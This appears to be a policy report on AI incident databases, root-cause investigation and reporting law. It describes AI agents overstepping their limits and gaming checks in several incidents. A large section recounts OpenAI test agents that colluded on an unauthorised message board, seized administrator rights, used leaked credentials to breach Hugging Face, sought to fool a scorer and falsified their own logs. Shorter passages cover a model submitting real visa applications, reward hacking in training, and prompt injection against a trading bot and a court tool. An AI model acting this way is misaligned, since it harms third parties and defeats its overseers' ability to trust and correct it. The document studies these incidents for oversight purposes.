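The OECD's total is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's, and it is growing much faster. The OECD had about 17,048 entries when the newest was dated 16 September 2026, and it added roughly 33 a day over the next 80 days. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database rose from 1697 on 21 September to at least 1836 on 27 November, or about two a day. Both databases cover the same world of AI systems, so the gap reflects what they count and how they find it. The OECD uses software to scan news from around the world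 and includes hazards, while the AI Incident Database depends on what its submitters find and its editors have time to process.

Daniel Atherton, the lead editor of the AI Incident Database, adds most of its new incidents. The database credits Atherton with 902, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters combined. Atherton's choice of what to investigate can visibly change the record. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases, and the cluster of Kosovo entries is partly a result of that search. The search preserved cases that international media had largely ignored. But at least a tenth of the incidents added in those three months came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

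The AI Incident Database is also short of money. According to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), its hosting costs rose sharply in December 2025 after a surge in traffic. The database is seeking long-term sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, and offers them direct input into its development. These companies benefit when their customers worry about AI incidents. There is no evidence that sponsors have influenced any entry, but a regulator should know who the sponsors are and what say they have in which incidents are included.

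### Sorting by cause and by harm

Researchers' schemes for classifying incidents, called taxonomies, mostly sort them by cause or by harm. In the case of the Australian medical record, the cause was software that produced a fabricated claim. The harm was the patient's distress, and the patient might also have received worse treatment if a doctor had believed the claim.

The best-known scheme for classifying causes in the AI Incident Database is Goals, Methods and Failures. Its annotators record what a system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. They mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only source is a news story. MIT's causal scheme instead classifies harms by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment.

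Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides harms into tangible ones, such as injury or financial loss, and intangible ones, which nobody can observe directly. MIT's scheme has seven broad domains and 24 subdomains. An official writing a rule on testing would learn more from incidents classified by cause, while one deciding which victims need protection would want them classified by harm.

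None of these schemes covers the whole AI Incident Database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the CSET scheme to 214 incidents and Goals, Methods and Failures to 188, out of more than 750. Several things explain the gaps:

- CSET's framework was meant to illustrate what annotators could do, and nobody planned to use it to label everything.
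- Goals, Methods and Failures looks for technical faults, so it doesn't suit cases like the Miaoli scam, where the technology worked.
- News stories often leave out the facts that annotators need.
- Annotators disagree, especially about intangible harm, and better instructions reduce the disagreement without removing it.

Software can fill most of the gaps. Abraham and colleagues report that a language model had sorted all 1,200 incidents in the database by October 2025 using MIT's schemes. This does not really contradict Sidhu and colleagues, since the labels come from MIT's separate tracker. But the value of the labels depends on how well the model extracts the facts from news stories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether the models classify incidents as consistently as people do.

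Poor labels also make it hard to find relevant cases. Ledford tested whether a policymaker could use the databases to learn how AI affects American workers. The OECD's monitor had a label for workers, and a search for January 2023 to August 2024 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. But the monitor had marked 35% of these incidents, or roughly 210, as future threats, meaning events that had not happened yet. Across all its incidents, the share was 25%.

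The AI Incident Database had no label for harm to workers from AI at work, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the news reports for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The search found 126 incidents, but only 57 were about such harm. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

The study shows how many irrelevant cases a keyword search returns, but not how many relevant ones it misses, because Ledford did not read the incidents that contained none of the keywords. Ledford also warns that relying on the news probably overrepresents some sectors. For example, journalists write a lot about actors whose likenesses AI has copied, but may never hear about a warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm cut.

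### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports about a product depends on how many people use it, how often it causes harm, and how often somebody reports the harm:

reports = uses × harm rate × probability of being reported

Suppose that a chatbot becomes more popular and safer from one year to the next, while journalists take more interest in it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million |
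| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 200 |
| Probability of being reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |
| Reports per million uses | 10 | 10 |

If reports of harm from a chatbot quadruple while its rate of harm halves, a newspaper could truthfully say that recorded incidents had risen by 300%, and most readers would conclude that the chatbot had become more dangerous.

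Calculating a rate requires the denominator, the number of uses, but that isn't enough to measure safety. An official who divided reports by uses would get 10 per million in both years and conclude that nothing had changed. To see that the chatbot had become safer, the official would also need to know that the proportion of harms reported had doubled. But twice as many people were harmed in the second year, so the case for helping victims might be stronger even though the product had improved.

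The probability of being reported is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. Statisticians sometimes estimate hidden totals by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 50, and 25 appear on both, the first list contains half the cases on the second. This suggests that it contains about half of all cases, so the total would be about 200. The method would work badly here because the AI databases draw on many of the same news stories. They are likely to share the cases that made headlines and miss the rest, so the estimate would be too low.

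The growth of the AI Incident Database is an ambiguous trend. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* covers 101 entry numbers for August to October 2025 and 108 for the next three months. Based on the entry numbering, there were 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July. That last rise is 36%, but it would be 22% without the 15 Kosovo entries. Some of the rest of the rise came from old cases, including an earthquake warning system that failed in Turkey in February 2023.

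According to the OECD's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. A regulator can learn very little about safety from this, because the share would also fall if newspapers published more stories about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

In the slides for the NIST workshop, McGregor suggested asking the simpler questions of whether exposure to the technology is rising or falling, and whether the technology is getting more or less safe per mile or use. For self-driving cars, McGregor answered that exposure is rising and harm per mile is falling. This approach sensibly avoids false precision, but answering the second question still requires some idea of the harm rate. Mandatory crash reports can provide that for cars, but nobody can provide it for most chatbots.

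### A check against official crash records

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can compare a public incident database with a more complete record. Companies that test these cars in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database for the 85 months up to February 2025.

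The two sets of monthly figures were barely related, with a correlation of 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers used the same rules to assign each month a risk phase from each source, the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance would have produced 9.7% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was 0.062.

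The comparison is slightly biased against the database. The database included Tesla crashes and a small number of events outside California, which the state's records would not contain. It also had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the sorting rules gave those months a label that no month in the official records received, so the two sources could not match. They agreed in about a third of the other 39 months. Even so, a regulator who relied on the database would have seen no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies were reporting collisions throughout.

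Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The number of incidents stayed flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles fell. They conclude that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than greater danger. This may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in safety.

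### Reading incidents like disease reports

Abraham and colleagues took their idea from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on case counts that were late and incomplete, so health agencies classified the situation into broad phases. The paper proposes six phases for each type of AI incident:

1. Nobody has recorded a case.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases are increasing faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
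4. Cases are common and stable, and controls have not reduced them much.
5. Cases still occur regularly, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Cases are rare because controls work.

Each phase would have its own suggested measures, ranging from early monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. Analysts would correct the figures for late reports, growth in use and media attention. A panel of experts would then decide which phase applied, because the statistics alone had performed poorly for cars.

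The paper's evidence for the panel is weak. The researchers used the database to work out when companies had started or stopped driving in California, and concluded that experts could make well-grounded judgements. But they had already studied the official records, so they knew what to look for. A better test would give the database to experts who had not seen those records.

Deepfakes are a harder case because there is no official count of their use. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured use by the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that people had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub. After these adjustments, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they varied several assumptions, but stars are a weak measure of use because a criminal can use a tool thousands of times without starring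 it.

The choice of phase also depended on judgement. Under the paper's six-phase rules, deepfakes belonged in the fifth phase, where controls are working. The researchers put them in the fourth, where controls are not working, because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their reason is defensible, but a regulator would respond very differently to the two labels, so a panel should publish its reasoning with its decision.

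Informal statements can quickly gain authority. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian cited a "study" in reporting that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, present this as a warning that such statements require care. Yet McGregor's June essay for companies and governments lists the Guardian's article among the database's achievements.

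### Who answers for the harm

News stories often describe reactions to a failure better than its technical causes. In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), researchers at the University of Cambridge used the AI Incident Database to study who takes responsibility after AI causes harm. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted the incidents by developer, deployer and the group harmed. They then examined the 48 incidents for which editors had recorded a public response from a company or person allegedly responsible.

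A response did not seem more likely when there was an identifiable company to blame. There were few or no formal responses to many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system. The strongest demands for new laws followed deepfake cases with no known developer or deployer. There was also tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

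These findings could help a legislator decide where voluntary accountability is failing, but they rest on few cases. Since editors began tagging responses in 2023, they have tagged one for only 5.8% of new incidents. A company may also have apologised to a victim privately, or in a statement that no submitter found. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the database is not a representative sample, and their comparisons of similar incidents are more useful than their percentages.

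### Using the records to write rules

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen. Several entries in the AI Incident Database concern lawyers whom courts sanctioned for filing citations that AI had made up. An official can confirm that this problem is real by checking the entries against the courts' decisions. Entries based only on allegations in a lawsuit are weaker evidence, because the court may still reject them.

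The records are also useful for finding failures that test designers might not have imagined. In May 2026, somebody reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. The same month, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the court's AI tool. Evaluators can turn cases like these into tests without knowing how common such failures are.

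Legislators can use incident databases to test draft wording against real cases. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, a page that groups incidents by the companies and systems involved, includes the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had earlier flagged and reviewed violent conversations by the person later identified as the suspect, and had banned the account. It did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. A law requiring companies to report "credible and imminent" threats might not have led OpenAI to report the conversations. A legislator who wanted such cases reported would need to set a lower threshold.

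Database entries don't show how common a harm is or whether it is increasing. Using them to compare companies is just as risky. ChatGPT appears in many entries about suicide and violence, but it also has an enormous number of users and is well known to journalists. Disclosure distorts the comparison further, because a company that searches millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds gives editors more to record than a competitor that doesn't search. McGregor told Bloomberg Government, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm caused by the least responsible one. A regulator who ranked companies by their number of entries would add to that problem and give them another reason not to disclose what they find.

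## Finding out why an incident happened

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on a live US State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

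An incident database could record all of this without fully explaining why the incident happened. The broken practice form explains why the model looked for another form, but not why it treated a real government website as an acceptable substitute. Anthropic could repair the form, cut the test off from the internet or change how it trains the model, and it would need to know the causes to choose well.

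Root cause analysis traces an incident back to the technical and organisational conditions that produced it. For each condition, investigators ask whether the incident would have happened without it, and then what brought that condition about. They usually find several causes, so the singular "root cause" is a little misleading.

### System, context and cognition

Airlines and air forces have long analysed accidents this way. One scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision, and the organisation's practices. Investigators might trace a pilot's mistake to fatigue, the fatigue to a badly planned roster, and the roster to the airline employing too few pilots.

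Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this approach to AI agents. They propose three categories of cause:

- System factors are choices that developers make when they build an agent. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffold.
- Contextual factors are the circumstances in which the agent works, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with false information.
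- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain of causes, and system and contextual factors make them more likely. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and a weak filter for incoming text is a system factor. The agent's cognitive error is treating the instructions as legitimate. The developer could improve the filter, and the company using the agent could block the page.

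Some causes fit more than one category. For example, a badly designed reward in training is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That advice is sensible for engineers, but a regulator comparing incidents across companies would need a stricter rule.

Sometimes even the developer is unsure of the cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. By contrast, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations a month later, the company attributed the behavior to a single change in the system prompt.

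### The records an investigator needs

An investigator needs different records to test each kind of explanation. Ezell and colleagues identify three main types: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The table applies these categories to the visa applications.

| Kind of cause | A question to answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
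| System | Had training rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any available route? | Training records and access to the model |
| Contextual | Why did the practice form fail, and why could the model reach the real one? | Error messages and the test's network settings |
| Cognitive | Did the model recognise that the website was real? | The pages it saw and the reasoning it wrote |

Public incident databases seldom contain an agent's instructions, written reasoning or browser history, because journalists usually have no access to them. Companies have reason to withhold these records, which can reveal customers' private information or trade secrets.

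Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies put some of this information in their incident reports and keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. The duty to keep records matters at least as much as the duty to report. Anthropic didn't find an incident from January until August 2026, and nobody could have investigated it if the company had deleted its transcripts after three months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

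The most closely studied AI incident so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside researchers each published a long account of it on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's is a technical report, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

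OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could hack. One was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it uses in its products.

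Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that for 30–40% of the programs, agents cannot reach the flag through the specified flaw. The instructions still told agents to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

Signs of trouble appeared in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal system that supplied them with software. An OpenAI team noticed this around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the system as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the system, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator rights. It made repairs and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood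 how significant the agents' communication was.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI was not running that check, yet the agents spent most of the following days looking for ways to deceive it.

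Hundreds of agents worked on shared projects. One acted as a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others deliberately ended their own runs, giving up any chance of passing, to gather information for the group.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials somebody had left exposed on the internet. The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems the next day, and about 700 agents took part. They gained administrator-level access to some of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories and other internal data.

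Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, after a further alert on its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it disclosed this publicly the next day.

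### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. Its best evidence is for the role of the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved.

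Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. This is hard to separate from the effect of the tasks, because an agent stops working once it solves its task but keeps going if the task is impossible.

OpenAI then searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour and found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating. For instance, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common during training, as did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. OpenAI also believes that teaching models to collaborate through an official tool led them to improvise their own channels.

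This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. A better test would be to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and see whether it still cheats. Such experiments are expensive, and an outsider could not run them without a lot of help from OpenAI.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they had its normal safeguards, which are the instructions and software it uses in its products. This is strong evidence that the test conditions contributed to the attack. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards would have prevented it. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven attackers out of 700, and a single agent found the credentials and shared them with the rest.

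The technical report contains much less about organisational causes. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it is reviewing its procedures separately. A regulator would want to know who had the authority to stop the June run, what they knew about the notes colleagues had seen in May, and whether stopping would have delayed a product. These are questions about supervision and organisation in the aviation scheme, but they have no obvious place in Ezell and colleagues' three categories. A regulator should extend those categories to cover them.

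### What the outside researchers added

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Forlini (2026) states in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were not looking for the exam's answers at all.

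METR's figures support a more cautious version. The researchers used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined when the attack was growing fastest. In its classifications, 97 had shown interest in the scorer, but 89 had also shown interest in finding solutions or other agents' work; the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail and considers the two motives hard to tell apart.

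What OpenAI should fix depends on why the agents attacked. If they attacked to steal answers, protecting the answers better might have prevented the attack. If they attacked to learn how to fool a scorer, OpenAI could have told them accurately how it would grade them, although that might have encouraged them to submit flags they had not earned.

METR also learned more about what the agents understood. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

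Clearer information about what was out of bounds would therefore probably not have been enough. An explicit prohibition might have helped. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked much less often once researchers added the words "DO NOT ATTACK".

The figure of 700 attackers can mislead without the total number of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands but withheld the exact number. If there were 20,000, only 6% found the message board and 3.5% took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, but these agents had already gone looking for ways to cheat and had found hundreds of others doing the same. Their rate is a poor estimate of how an ordinary agent would behave, though it is a good reason to worry about agents influencing one another.

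OpenAI's own report did not give the number of attackers. The company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total instead of the planned two, and what they learned on the extra visits shows how much an investigation depends on access.

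On the first visit, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts of agents' work, followed by about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the set was, the researchers picked messages from the board at random and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They found only a minority, and OpenAI later estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

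For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. It selected them with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The researchers could now match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection, although some transcripts had gaps. They discovered only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their records, so a report based on the original two days would have missed this.

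OpenAI had considerable control over the rest of the investigation:

- It set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. They did not examine the message boards that agents used in training in May, or the further break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, as well as the role of ExploitGym. They left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.
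- The researchers could describe the general scope and terms freely, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not public. It withheld details of how it had trained the research model and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers had put more than 100 in their private report.
- The researchers could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident.

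METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the published text.

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms cannot be independent. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. A company that dislikes the findings can also decline to invite the same people next time. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive claims.

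The criticism is largely right about the terms, but dismissing the findings would be a mistake. The researchers contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive and published evidence that agents had tampered with the company's records. A regulator can reasonably rely on their findings about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The only account of the causes in training and the quality of OpenAI's response is OpenAI's own, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

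### Unreliable records and unreliable readers

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified entries showing what they had done. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive human investigators.

The figure of 96 is a minimum, because METR's search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Skilful falsifications would also be harder to notice than clumsy ones. METR argues that if agents had progressed to serious tampering, the transcripts would probably also contain cases of intermediate severity. This argument is reasonable, but it would fail if the agents had improved quickly or if the search had missed the intermediate cases too.

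OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. Both could be true if OpenAI was referring to a separate set of logs, so an official should ask which logs it meant.

The best protection against tampering is a second record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face had evidence from its own systems, and in its forensic analysis it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators can compare such a record with the developer's transcripts. If the two agree, tampering is much less likely to have distorted the account.

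The researchers also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, although the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which Semafor explains was the agents' own unauthorised message board.

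METR found no evidence that its AI analysts had lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed. Future investigators should repeat at least part of such an analysis with a model from another developer. They should also give more weight to what a search of the transcripts finds than to what it does not find. Unlike the existence of the message board, the apparent absence of serious attempts to deceive humans depends on an AI analyst's judgement.

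### Making investigations routine

In late July, shortly before its agreement with OpenAI, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would try to find out what drove the agents, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The Decoder lists the access METR considers necessary, and the Hugging Face investigation provided only some of it.

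| Access that METR recommends | What it had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | A bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Retraining without suspect data | Out of scope |

An investigator would need the missing items to trace the behaviour back to training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one.

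METR had already started to collect incidents from several companies. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder, the report includes 44 incidents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary of the work, gives no total but says the incidents came from private reports from the companies, cheating in METR's own tests, and public documents such as system cards. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection.

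The collection mixes tests with real work, and the companies chose what to report privately, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Its main value is in the pattern METR identified, in which agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

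Two months later, agents that had been given impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face. In AISI's test the same month, some of the agents that overstepped had instructions that mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Developers could have used the May findings to check their tests for impossible tasks. They would not have known to do this from a simple count of incidents.

Nothing ensures that such investigations take place. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that recent investigations were voluntary and limited, and that current reporting rules do not reliably lead to independent ones. Fortune (2026) published a similar warning that no independent institution would have discovered the hacking incidents or confirmed what happened if the companies had kept quiet.

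### The example of air accidents

Several critics want the US government to investigate. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration to open an independent inquiry with support from outside auditors. Arnold and Llerena propose a permanent federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents.

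The NTSB can compel companies to hand over documents and witnesses to testify. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and relevant records after an accident. Manufacturers and airlines take part because investigators need their expertise, but they do not decide which questions the board may ask or what it publishes about the cause. An investigator of AI incidents with these powers could have examined OpenAI's training runs and its decision not to stop the June evaluation. It would still have needed OpenAI's engineers to explain the systems.

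The board also keeps its search for causes separate from decisions about blame. It determines a "probable cause" and recommends improvements, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules and courts decide who pays. US law bars litigants from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though they can use much of the underlying factual material. This separation is meant to make people more willing to explain their mistakes.

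AI companies have similar reasons to be guarded. OpenAI, for example, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that can keep experts' findings out of court. But separating investigations from decisions about blame could hide facts that victims and regulators need. A workable rule would protect the investigators' conclusions and leave the original logs available to courts and enforcement agencies.

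Published findings let the whole industry learn from one company's accident. The NTSB normally releases the basic facts within about a month and a full report after a year or more. OpenAI and METR published their findings only 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. AI developers may release several new models in a year, so an AI investigator would need to publish its urgent recommendations much sooner than that.

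In some respects, an AI incident is harder to investigate than a plane crash. A crash is obvious, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its agents were responsible. Aircraft also carry protected recorders whose data the crew cannot rewrite, while OpenAI's agents had falsified some of the evidence. Developers could copy their logs to a separate system that agents cannot access, and a regulator could require this in advance.

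AI incident investigators would have the great advantage of being able to replay the misbehaviour under different conditions, as AISI did with Mythos 5. To do this for the Hugging Face attack, they would need OpenAI to preserve the research model and the test environment and let them run both.

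## Which incidents must be reported to governments

OpenAI chose to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack. According to California officials, the company had no duty to report the attack to its home state. Regulators can investigate only the incidents they hear about, so their ability to investigate depends heavily on which incidents the law requires companies to report.

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's reporting requirement took effect in January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027, so they did not apply to any of the 2026 cases.

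### The European rules

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

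Article 73 of the Act applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where it happened. If that country is unknown, the provider reports in the country where the organisation using the system has its place of business, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance.

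The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. The warning is early only in a limited sense, because an incident must have caused harm before it meets the definition. A report might still alert authorities to a dangerous product before it harms many more people.

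Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

| What happened | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
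| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum times, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement. Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for widespread infringements of the law. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must report what they know and record what is missing.

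The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's own list of harms does not include them. Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the Commission has said serious incidents include such breaches, but that its guidance is not binding. A company that reported a hack could therefore argue that it did so voluntarily.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

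### The American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
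- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
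- The developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
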